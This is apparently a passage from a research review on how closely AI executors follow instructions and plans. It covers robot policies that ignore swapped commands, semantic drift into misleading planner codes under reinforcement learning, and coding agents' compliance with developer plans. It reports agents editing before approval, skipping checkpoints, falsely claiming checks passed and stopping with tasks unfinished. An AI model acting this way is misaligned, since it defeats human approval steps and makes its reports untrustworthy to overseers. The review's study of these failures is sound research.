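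Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the best-controlled instruction swap. They tested a robot arm in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and physical robots in six scenes. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In the simulation, all of these objects had appeared in the training data. They recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to handle and whether it finished the task with that object.

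| Policy | Went for the named object | Finished with it | Went for the original object | Finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
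| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

π0.5 comes from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T from Nvidia, and both are vision-language-action models. The other two are world-action models. All four reach about 98% or more on the same simulated tasks with the original instructions, so an ordinary evaluation would rate them as excellent at following commands.

Lack of skill does not explain these results. When π0.5 went for the newly named object in simulation, it finished the task almost nine times in ten. On the physical robot it finished about half the time, but it still went for the old object in four trials out of five. The benchmark in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise reports how often the gripper touches the named object separately from how often the robot completes the task.

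### Why the instruction loses

The training data offers a plausible explanation, since a model that copies recorded actions needs the instruction only when the scene does not already determine the next action. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a model with the instruction hidden throughout. That model averaged 44.6% success across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. In one case from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the experimenters replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with a string such as "xxx", and the arm made almost the same movements. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

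The instruction still affects the robot's behavior, though. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence and scored the robot on the original task. On tasks where the scene reveals the object, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves several different tasks, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. This fits the explanation from the training data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted little to rephrasing or to the names of absent objects, but strongly to empty instructions and to directional words.

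*InstructMove* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Its scenes allow several feasible actions, so only the instruction determines which one is correct. In 100 fixed scenes, π0.5 lifted the correct object 48% of the time under the normal instruction and 53% when a new instruction named a different target. π0.5 also often grasped something when the instruction named no valid target, so the instruction affected which object it took more than whether it took one.

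Together these results suggest that whether models follow commands depends on whether the training and test scenes make the words necessary. They are less informative about any fixed ability to understand language. Jiang and colleagues found that the information was present even when the robots ignored it. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could identify the newly named object with high accuracy. But the instruction contributed little to generating movement compared with the images, and the model's attention often stayed on the old object. A supervisor who knows that the executor has registered a command therefore has only weak evidence that it will carry the command out.

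### Changing the command halfway

A planner that replans will sometimes replace a subgoal after the executor has started on it. *DeRail* (2026) tests this case on five robot policies by switching the instruction, at a chosen step, to another task in the same scene. The experimenters discarded any movements left over from the old instruction and cleared the policy's memory of earlier steps, so that it had only the current scene and the new instruction to act on.

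On LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the switch came at step 10, and 34.4% when it came at step 25. On a second simulated benchmark, based on CALVIN, its success rate fell from 23.3% for early switches to 0.8% for late ones. A late switch is harder even for a robot that follows instructions perfectly, because the robot may have to put something down or cross the table. But in many runs the arm kept moving towards the original object, and sometimes it completed the original task.

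The experimenters also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction partway through a task. When the gripper was already near an object, the arm often grasped it anyway. Ordinary demonstrations contain hardly any examples of stopping at that point, because a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to pick it up.

The remedy they propose is informative about the cause. At each step they query the same policy twice or more, once with the new instruction and once with the instruction for each task that might be pulling the arm off course. They then push the movement further in the direction that distinguishes them:

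a_final = a_new + λ Σ_h (1/d_h) (a_new − a_h)

Here a_new is the movement predicted under the new instruction, a_h is the movement predicted under an interfering instruction h, and λ sets the overall strength of the correction. The distance d_h is the average distance from the gripper to the nearest points on recorded trajectories for task h, so nearby tasks get a larger correction. This adjustment raised π0.5's success on the CALVIN tasks from 5.8% to 54.6% in the middle range of switching times. It required no training, so the policy must already have been capable of many of the switches it had failed. The new instruction was changing the predicted movement in the right direction, but by too little.

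The method needs a list of candidate tasks with recorded demonstrations. A simpler version that uses only the previous instruction needs neither, but works less well. The researchers also retrained the policy on successful runs guided by the correction, which adds the missing examples of turning away from an object.

It is unclear how far these results apply to text agents. A camera image is a much richer input than a short instruction, and robot datasets are unusually repetitive. *LA4VLA* (2026) found that opposite instructions no longer produced clearly different movements when the image was replaced with another from the same scene, an effect with no obvious equivalent in a text game. Language models also start with far more practice at following written commands. But recordings can make the words redundant for any executor trained by imitation, and a text executor trained this way might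 appear to follow its subgoals just as well until someone changed them.

### How a private code can earn reward

An executor can also depend heavily on subgoals that mislead anyone who reads them. In the earlier example, where the mug is in the fridge, suppose the planner writes "open the cabinet" but the executor happens to open the fridge and the task succeeds. If both are learning from task reward, the planner becomes more likely to write "open the cabinet" in that situation, and the executor becomes more likely to open the fridge when it reads those words. With enough repetition, the models always get the mug even though the planner writes about cabinets, a change in meaning called semantic drift.

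Researchers had already reported semantic drift in negotiation dialogues and machine translation when Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied it in planners and executors in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. They began with a small game in which the planner sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor reads only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

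Let θ_I be the probability that the planner sends the message that names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. If triangles and squares are equally common, the expected reward is

J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

The first product covers the cases where the planner and executor both use the words normally. The second covers the cases where the planner names the wrong button and the executor pushes the right one. Both earn the same reward because the reward doesn't depend directly on the message.

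Training by small steps up the gradient of J changes θ_I in proportion to θ_E − ½, and θ_E in proportion to θ_I − ½. Adding the two shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 moves away from zero at a rate proportional to its size. If it starts above zero, both probabilities rise to 1 and the words keep their meaning. If it starts below zero, both fall to 0 and the meanings are reversed. For example, if an executor pushes the named button 70% of the time and a planner names the right one 20% of the time, the probabilities add up to 0.9, so both fall to 0. Training raises the expected reward from 0.38 to 1, but the planner ends up always naming the wrong button and the executor always pushing the other one.

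With a planner that starts at 40%, the sum is 1.1 and the same executor keeps the words' English meanings. An executor that mostly understands the words therefore drifts only if its planner starts out worse than chance. A planner that has learned from human instructions is unlikely to start that badly, so the result is less alarming than it first appears. With a larger vocabulary, though, a planner could presumably be good overall and still misuse a few words.

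Jacob and colleagues then added a second task with the reward reversed, so that a triangle calls for blue. Each task has its own planner, and both planners share one executor. Suppose again that the executor starts at 70%, and that both planners output "push red" after a triangle 20% of the time. Because the first planner is then usually wrong and the second usually right, the first task trains the executor to reverse the words, the second trains it to follow their normal meaning, and the two effects cancel exactly. Meanwhile, because the executor tends to push the named button, the first planner learns to output "push red" more often after a triangle, and the second learns to output it less often. Once the planners differ in this way, both tasks reward the executor for taking the words literally.

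Jacob and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any executor that starts above one half keeps the normal meanings, whatever the planners' starting point. A code that suits one planner's mistakes doesn't suit the other's. The proof assumes that the two planners start identical and each model has a single parameter, so it explains the mechanism but is weak evidence about large systems.

### Drift in a strategy game

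For a more realistic test, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks the opponent's base. An earlier project had recorded 5,392 games in which one person gave written instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and another carried them out. The planner and executor first learned to imitate these people. The planner could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its instructions remained ordinary English even if their meanings changed. Both models then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

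In the single-task version, one planner and one executor trained together under the original rules. In the multitask version, three planners shared an executor, and each planner had different rules for which units were strong against which. Agents trained only by imitation won 30.3% of games under the original rules. Single-task training raised this to 65.7% and multitask training to 76.5%.

To look for drift, Jacob and colleagues paired each executor with planners it had not trained with. One of these had only imitated people, so its words should have had their human meanings. The others had trained under three further sets of rules, called D, E and F. The win rates were:

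| Executor's training | Its own planner, original rules | Imitation planner, original rules | Planner and rules D | Planner and rules E | Planner and rules F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% | 74.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% | 88.3% | 72.9% | 87.3% |

The multitask executor did better than the other executor with every new planner, as expected if the meanings of its words had drifted less. But it was already the stronger player. Both executors lost about 16 or 17 points when they switched from their own planner to the imitation planner, and some of that loss must be due to the imitation planner's weaker strategy. So the win rates alone are only moderate evidence about whether the words kept their meaning.

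They do show that the executor used the instructions it read. Under rules D, the multitask executor won 88.3% of games with the planner trained for those rules and 33.2% with a planner that chose instructions at random. This is a kind of swap test on a trained executor, but it measures the effect on winning, not on individual actions.

Jacob and colleagues also tested the executors' actions directly. They sampled instructions to build a particular unit, gave them to each executor, and recorded which unit it built. They arranged the results in a grid of units named against units built, and added up the probabilities in the cells where the two differed. An executor that always built the named unit would score 0. The single-task executor scored 2.98 and the multitask executor 1.98. If the grid covers the six kinds of unit in the game, the single-task executor built the wrong unit about half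 the time on average, and the multitask executor about a third of the time. Jacob and colleagues give totals only for these two executors, so some of the mismatch may already have been present after imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most, towards "spearman", probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in the game. An executor that misread the instruction won more often, and training reinforced the misreading. This drift only requires a misreading that increases reward, whereas drift in the signalling game requires an unlucky start, since the reversed code there is no better than the normal one. The executor that opens the fridge when told to open the cabinet also benefits from its misreading.

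### Remedies and what they cost

Multitask training needs related tasks that use the same words in different ways, and it sometimes performs worse than single-task training. With three times as much practice, single-task training reached 91.4% on one set of rules and multitask training reached 83.5%, although multitask training did better in the other three comparisons.

A more direct solution is to freeze the executor, as Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) did at DeepMind in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*. Their agent works in a simulated 3-D world, where it has to reach a golden apple behind a gate that opens when the agent puts an object of the right colour on a sensor. The two harder tasks include distracting objects, so the agent has to explore to find out which one it needs. For training data, one person watched and typed instructions while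 another controlled the avatar.

The executor learned to imitate the second person from the instructions and the camera view, and its parameters then stayed fixed. The planner issued a new command every eight time steps. Ahuja and colleagues argue that because the executor could no longer change, the two could not develop a private protocol, and the planner had to use commands that an executor trained on human instructions could follow.

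The planner learned from two signals at once:

L = w_BC · L_BC + w_RL · L_RL

L_BC is a supervised language loss, which falls as the planner's commands become more like those the human instructor gave in the same situation. L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, based on reaching the apple, and w_BC and w_RL are the weights on the two losses. With either loss alone, the agent learned none of the tasks in the training time allowed. With one loss weighted a thousand times more than the other, it learned only the easy tasks. Comparable weights worked best. A flat agent with the same data also learned only the easy tasks.

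The language loss needs recorded human commands, and too much weight on it makes the planner copy people instead of learning what works. The planner seems to have learned sensible behavior from reward, judging by its vocabulary. In the hard tasks it used "Drop it" and "Move back" much more often, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest it did so to correct the executor's mistakes and look around.

Freezing the executor fixes how it reads the planner's words, but the planner can still change how it uses them. If θ_E is fixed at 0.3 in the signalling game, the executor usually pushes the wrong button. The planner's gradient is then negative, so it learns to name the button that should not be pushed, and its plans become misleading. A frozen executor that mostly ignores its instructions, as the robot arms did, instead gives the planner almost no signal about which words to choose. The language loss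 helps in both cases by tying the planner's commands to human usage, so a design that freezes the executor but drops the language loss is less safe than it looks.

Freezing the executor also lowers performance, because the executor can't learn from its mistakes. The training comparisons in *Multi²* suggest by how much in text environments. With an imitation-trained planner, an executor that had only imitated experts solved 22.5% of TextCraft tasks, while one trained by reinforcement learning solved 35.6%. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the scores were 60.5 and 67.6. The combination closest to the DeepMind design, a planner trained by reinforcement learning with an imitation-trained executor, did worst on TextCraft (12.5%) and ScienceWorld (48.8), but on ALFWorld it beat the version in which both models only imitated. The researchers attribute the poor results to reinforcement learning being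 unstable for planning, so a stronger language loss might have helped.

Lu and colleagues do something similar in TextCraft, where the planner practises with an executor that has already finished training. If the executor can't reach a proposed subgoal within a set number of steps, the simulation returns the planner to where it started. The planner therefore learns which subgoals this particular executor can achieve. But a program generated the original subgoals, and Lu and colleagues accept that these may be hard to interpret. If they are, freezing the executor preserves that problem along with the subgoals' original meanings.

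A softer option is to let the executor learn while penalising large changes. During its online stage, *Multi²* minimises

L = −E[ w · log π_on(a | g, o) ] + η · E[ KL(π_on ‖ π_off) ]

where π_on is the executor being trained, π_off is the version from before the online stage, and w is larger for actions with better expected returns. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones for the same subgoal and observation, and η, set at 0.02, controls how much this matters. Its purpose is stable training, and results without it varied more between runs. It should also slow any drift, though it applies equally to useful changes. The fixed planner probably helps too. In the signalling game, a planner that is right more than half the time always pushes its executor towards the normal meaning of the words.

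### Drift in current agents

The measurements of drift described here were made in 2021 on recurrent networks trained on one game with a menu of 500 instructions, so they don't give a rate for agents built on large language models. The success rates reported for GLIDER, HiPER and Multi² couldn't reveal drift. *Multi²* does discuss "objective drift", but this means an agent losing track of its goal over a long task, with signs such as invalid commands and repeated actions.

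There are two reasons to expect less drift in current systems. A pretrained language model has seen the word "cabinet" in very many contexts, so the planner and executor both start close to normal usage, well inside the region where the signalling game is stable. Training runs are also often short and include some penalty for moving away from the original model. Neither protects much against drift like the swordman case, where a misreading earns more reward than the literal meaning. HiPER is the most exposed of the three, because its reward depends on the finished task and its executor can see enough to tell when the subgoal is wrong.

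The grid from MiniRTS would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could give the executor human-written subgoals before and after reinforcement learning and count how often it follows them. Without the earlier count, a word whose meaning changed during training would look the same as one the executor never understood.

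## How closely coding agents follow a plan written by their developers

Coding agents provide the largest direct measurements of plan adherence and something close to the swap test that is missing for text games. Their developers often write a plan into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every task. A single model, not trained as one half of a hierarchy, then does all the work with both the plan and the task in view.

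Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, varied a developer-written plan and recorded what the agent did. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search a code repository, edit files and run commands. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that users reported in real software projects. The agent resolves an issue if its change to the code passes tests that the agent never saw. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Mistral's Devstral-small, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The current version of the paper covers 21,120 trajectories, or recorded runs of the agent, while earlier versions covered 16,991.

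### The plan and its scores

SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate the repository to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a script, patch the code, and validate the patch by testing it. Several other coding agents come with similar plans, and some of their prompts include instructions to follow every step in order.

Liu and colleagues sort the actions in a trajectory into phases and compute three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the trajectory. The order score is the share that appear in the planned order. Fidelity is 1 if the agent adds no phases of its own, and it falls as the agent adds more. (Their names for these are plan phase compliance, plan order compliance and plan phase fidelity.) Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

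compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

| Trajectory | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four phases, one out of place | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, patch, validate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces the score more than doing a phase out of order. An agent that does little of the plan can also score fairly high. One that navigates and then stops gets about 0.40.

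These scores need no language-model judge, so they are inexpensive and repeatable. They are also coarse, because they measure whether the agent carried out a phase, not how well. For example, a reproduction script that tests the wrong thing still counts as reproduction.

Liu and colleagues tried seven settings besides the standard plan. One leaves out the reproduction phase, and another leaves out validation. A third adds regression testing, which runs the project's existing tests at the beginning and end, and a fourth adds a summary of the changes before submission. Of the other three, one moves reproduction to after the patch, one repeats the standard plan in the context every five steps, and one has no plan.

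### Compliance and success

Devstral-small followed the standard plan most closely. The other three models tended to skip reproduction, and when the DeepSeek models included it, they often put it before navigation. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also often ran the project's existing tests, which lowered their fidelity because the standard plan doesn't mention those tests.

The table below gives overall compliance under six of the altered settings, always measured against the plan the agent received. The number before each slash is for runs that resolved the issue, and the number after it is for runs that didn't.

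| Plan setting | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Added regression tests | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Added summary | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
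| Reproduction after patch | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Adding a summary hardly changed compliance for any model except DeepSeek-R1, so the other three models' scores in that row are close to their scores under the standard plan.

If following the plan made agents succeed, resolved runs should follow it more closely than unresolved ones. Under the standard plan, this link was positive and statistically significant for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. It was also positive for DeepSeek-V3, but so weak that it could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unresolved runs usually followed the plan more closely, though this could also be chance (p = 0.285).

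These links between compliance and success are weak evidence that following the plan causes success. DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs covered only about a quarter of the planned phases, even when the plan was repeated in its context. In several of the altered settings, the model often wrote its commands as plain text instead of in the format SWE-agent accepts, and the program ended the run after repeated errors. Such a run scores low on compliance and also fails, so it can't show whether following the plan would have helped. The same thing probably happened under the standard plan, and if so, it explains a good part of R1's link between compliance and success.

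GPT-5 mini's negative link between compliance and success probably reflects problem difficulty. On easier problems, where the issue description tends to contain everything needed to find the bug, it often skipped reproduction and went straight from navigation to the patch. It followed the plan more closely on harder problems, so its most compliant runs were disproportionately ones it was likely to fail anyway. A better comparison would be to run the agent many times on one problem and check whether the compliant attempts succeed more often.

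### The same phases without the plan

Liu and colleagues deleted the plan to find out how much of the compliance came from it. The agent then received only a short request to change the code to meet the requirements in the issue.

Without a plan, Devstral-small still started with navigation, and most of its trajectories still went through reproduction, patch and validation in that order, with some other phases in between. GPT-5 mini also kept most of the standard sequence, but often skipped reproduction. A good deal of these two models' high compliance scores therefore reflects what they do by default. The DeepSeek models' trajectories shrank largely to navigation and patch, with reproduction or validation missing.

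All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose default behavior already resembled the plan. It was substantial for the DeepSeek models, especially R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely when given it. Most of the issues that the agent resolved only with the plan were of medium difficulty.

A plan can therefore matter a lot even to an agent that follows it poorly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's text keeps the model's step-by-step reasoning on target even when the model doesn't carry out every phase. The DeepSeek trajectories were also shorter and simpler without a plan, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the agent settling on an answer too early. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that deleting a paragraph of the prompt changed the outcome. A paragraph of sensible advice without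 a sequence of steps might have worked as well.

### Changing the plan

The altered plans come closer to a swap test, because they show whether the agent changes its behaviour to match.

When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway. In resolved runs, Devstral-small's fidelity was 0.53, compared with 0.80 with the added summary, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.76, compared with 0.84. Both nearly always did every phase that remained in the plan, in order. Their compliance fell almost entirely because they did more than the plan contained.

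The omission still had some effect, as both models reproduced the bug less consistently under this plan than with no plan. So the agents' behavior depended partly on habit and partly on the plan.

The DeepSeek models appear to follow the same plan more closely, with fidelity between 0.95 and 0.98, but they usually skipped reproduction anyway. Their coverage was mostly 0.67, the score for completing two of the three remaining phases.

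Moving reproduction is the cleanest test because it changes only the order of the plan's four phases. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan required, but it also did this with no plan. The new order made little difference to Devstral-small's sequence of phases, as the model mostly kept reproducing the bug before patching. In resolved runs, its order score was 0.75, the score for one phase out of place, while its coverage stayed at 0.99.

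Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is the more useful order for a model that relies on reproduction to find the fault, but a model repeating a routine regardless of which order is better would behave the same way. The success rates give little support to Liu and colleagues' explanation. They fell moderately for both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini under the reordered plan, whereas an agent that had simply corrected a bad instruction should have done about as well as before. An experiment in which the model's usual order works less well than the planned one could separate the two explanations.

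Adding phases to the plan had mixed results. A summary phase, which comes after the repair, made little difference to three of the models. When a regression testing phase was added, DeepSeek-V3 covered only 56% to 59% of the plan's phases, and its success rate fell. Liu and colleagues think that running the existing tests early produced long output, which diverted the model from finding the bug to setting up the test environment. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did well with this phase, but they had already been running those tests without being told to.

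Running the existing tests counted as a deviation under the standard plan but as compliance once the plan included regression testing, so every model's fidelity score rose to 1.00 in that setting. Devstral-small's score rose from about 0.80, and much of that increase came from the plan now including tests the model was already running.

### Why an incomplete plan did worse than none

Liu and colleagues found that, overall, agents did worse with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan. This is surprising at first, since a plan with three good phases seems more helpful than no plan.

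Leaving a step out of a plan can hurt performance partly because agents then do that step less often. With no plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed their usual routine, which included reproducing the issue. With a plan that omitted reproduction, they did it less, and their success rates dropped notably. GPT-5 mini's success rate also fell sharply when the plan omitted validation, because it normally uses that phase to catch and improve wrong patches before submitting. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan, did only slightly worse.

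DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands on 349 problems under the plan without reproduction, and on 413 with the harmless summary added. Because both removing a phase and adding one led to these failures, the quality of the plan probably wasn't the cause. Liu and colleagues speculate that R1's reinforcement learning favoured short-term reward, but they did not test this. R1's results inflate the apparent harm of a bad plan, and the finding is more convincing for the other models.

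The finding also covers only one kind of bad plan, a sensible plan with a gap in it. None of the eight settings contained a false instruction, such as a pointer to the wrong file, so they don't test whether an agent would notice one.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

GPT-5 mini resolved 34 issues only when it had no plan, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test. The model then kept patching the code and failing its own test. Without the plan, it skipped the reproduction test and wrote the correct patch.

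Luck accounts for many of these cases. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that the same agent often solved a problem in one run and failed it in another. DeepSeek-R1 had the same outcome in all three runs on only 287 of the 500 problems, and GPT-5 mini, the most consistent of the four models, did on 401. Counting only problems with stable outcomes, the gains from having no plan shrank to 4 problems for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

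Even these smaller counts may include some cases that are due to chance. An agent that solves a problem one time in ten will fail it three times in a row 73% of the time, and it can then succeed under another plan by luck. The hand inspection is better evidence than the counts because it identifies how the plan caused the failures.

Other work on coding agents suggests that a plan is especially likely to mislead at the reproduction step. A common safeguard is to run the new test on the unfixed code and keep it only if it fails. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that this doesn't show the test fails for the reported reason. A test with a missing import would pass the check. Tests can also be too narrow. According to *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026),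 generated tests can fit the issue's wording so closely that they accept a patch that leaves the underlying cause in place. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) adds that the value of a reproduction test depends partly on what the agent does with the results, so even a correct test may not help.

An agent that drops reproduction when it can't write a sound test is therefore behaving sensibly. Running the project's existing tests without being asked is also sensible, because a patch can pass the reproduction test and break something elsewhere that only the existing tests will reveal. Both choices lower the agent's compliance score. GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping reproduction on easy issues is another deviation that looks reasonable, since it saves work when the issue already contains enough information.

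In all of these cases, the skipped or added step is there only to help the agent get the patch right. Some steps have a different purpose. If a developer writes "wait for approval before editing", an agent that edits early defeats the purpose of the step, however good its patch is. For steps like these, success on hidden tests doesn't show whether the deviation was justified.

Coding agents seem to depart from plans written by their developers fairly often. *AgentLens* (2026) includes a summary of 32 reviews of coding-agent trajectories, all focused on whether the agent followed its instructions. At least 15 describe workflow failures, such as skipping or merging steps, editing before approval, or running past a mandatory checkpoint. One agent skipped from Step 2 to Step 8. At least 10 describe faulty checking, including agents that claimed every check had passed when some had failed. An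 automated judge appears to have written the summary, and the sample is small, so the counts are better treated as examples of what goes wrong than as rates.

Developers also write lasting instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines how well agents comply with them. It notes that earlier studies had catalogued what these files contain without checking whether agents follow specific instructions. Much of this text consists of project-specific constraints and conventions, which a model is less likely to have learned as general habits. Compliance with them should therefore be better evidence that an agent follows instructions than compliance with a plan that most coding models follow unprompted.

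### Reminders

In the last setting, the standard plan reappeared in the context every five steps. Success rates rose for all four models, both overall and on the subset of problems with stable outcomes. Liu and colleagues report that the reminders kept the agent from starting side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

Compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models. So for most of the models, the reminders helped without making the agent cover more of the phases or follow them in a better order. They may have changed what the agent did within each phase, which these scores don't measure. They may also have worked by repeating that there was a bug to fix, in which case a one-line reminder of the task, which Liu and colleagues didn't test, would do as well.

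People who build coding agents already use reminders for a similar reason. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose system prompt instructs it to finish all its tasks before stopping. The agent complies for the first few turns, but later says it is done with half the list incomplete. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would use tokens (the units of text a model reads) on instructions the agent doesn't need at that point. The system instead keeps a catalogue of short reminders and inserts one when needed, for example when the agent tries to finish with an item still open on its to-do list. These reminders only repeat existing instructions. The two approaches have no common test, so it is unclear whether targeted reminders work better than reminders every five steps.

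### Suggested causes

Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for the agents' deviations, and their experiments support them unequally.

The best-supported explanation is that models learn a way of working during training and fall back on it. In the settings without a plan and with a reordered plan, the models followed routines that differed from model to model and persisted despite the prompt. It is reasonable to infer that these routines come from training, since all four models ran inside the same program with the same prompts. But nobody altered the training or examined the training data, so the study doesn't establish which part of training produced a given routine. The models often didn't follow a different plan, but the study doesn't show that a model with a strong routine is unable to.

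The second explanation is a crowded context. As file contents, command output and error messages pile up, the plan becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, and each choice depends more on the latest feedback. The gains from reminders fit this account, but other results from the same study fit it poorly as an explanation of why some models comply less than others. Liu and colleagues drew the trajectories as graphs of actions. Devstral-small had the largest and most tangled graphs, averaging 86 nodes and 64 loops, and it was the most compliant model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 15 nodes and 4 loops, and they skipped more phases. Across the runs, compliance had a very weak positive correlation with trajectory size, whereas crowding would predict a negative one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the size of an action graph isn't a token count. A direct test would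 track whether an agent is more likely to abandon a phase the further back the plan is in its context.

The third explanation is contamination. The models may have been trained on SWE-bench Verified problems, or on successful trajectories for solving them. An agent could then produce the right patch, or go through the standard phases, from memory.

To check, Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers used licensing restrictions to keep its code out of training data. They kept the 31 of its 266 Python problems that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan. Average compliance across the agents dropped by 13%. The DeepSeek models mostly alternated between navigation and patching, and often never reached validation. Most agents still skipped reproduction, so they scored relatively well on the plan that leaves it out.

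Either contamination or difficulty could explain the drop. An agent that can't find the bug may never reach the later phases, whether or not it has seen the benchmark. The experiment used 31 problems, selected because some model had succeeded on them, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a compliance score from familiar, easier tasks may overstate how closely the same agent follows the same plan on harder ones.

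The study also tested only one agent program, SWE-agent, so some of the behaviour may come from that program rather than from the models. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well follow prompts more closely. Developers wrote every plan and put it in the prompt, and agents may treat plans they write themselves differently.

Nor had anyone trained these models specifically to follow whatever plan they receive. Liu and colleagues recommend such training, with different plans for different tasks instead of one fixed routine. *OPRD* (2026) describes a training method that goes partway towards this. The model first learns from examples of following explicit constraints and feedback. Then, when it fails a coding task in a way that could be corrected, the method builds reminders from the record of the failed run. Some cover the whole trajectory and draw on the final test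 results, while others concern a single decision. Only a teacher model sees the reminders. The model being trained learns to match the teacher's behaviour without them, so it should eventually act as though it had been reminded.

This could teach an agent to keep to constraints over a long task without reminders in its context. But because the corrections start from failures, the method would not correct an agent that skipped a planned step and still passed the tests.

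## How often agents carry out the plans they write themselves

The plans in *From Plan to Action* came from developers and listed much the same phases for every task. Many agents instead write their own plan after reading the task. In tests by Oota and colleagues, agents usually failed to carry out all of a plan they had just written when only the prompt required them to follow it, even though the same model wrote the plan and picked the actions.

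### The rule for keeping a plan

Oota and colleagues prompted three models without training them: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were 134 ALFWorld games, the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204). They ran every condition with three random seeds and capped each run at 24 actions.

The model first picks one of four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A hierarchical plan breaks the task into subgoals, then breaks each subgoal into smaller steps. A search plan lists several alternative ways to reach the goal.

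Oota and colleagues compare runs with no plan to runs where the plan is given as text and runs where a program enforces the plan.

A rule-based program checks the plan-as-text runs. It discards plan text that describes no action, then tries to match each remaining step to one of the agent's actions by type and target. It counts the plan as kept only if every scorable step has a match and the matches occur in the declared order. Extra actions are allowed, such as going to a second countertop when the first has no mug.

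Each run either passes or fails, so an agent that carries out five of the six steps in its plan fails, just like one that ignores the plan completely.

### The rates, and two discrepancies

The table gives the share of plan-as-text runs in which the agent kept its plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
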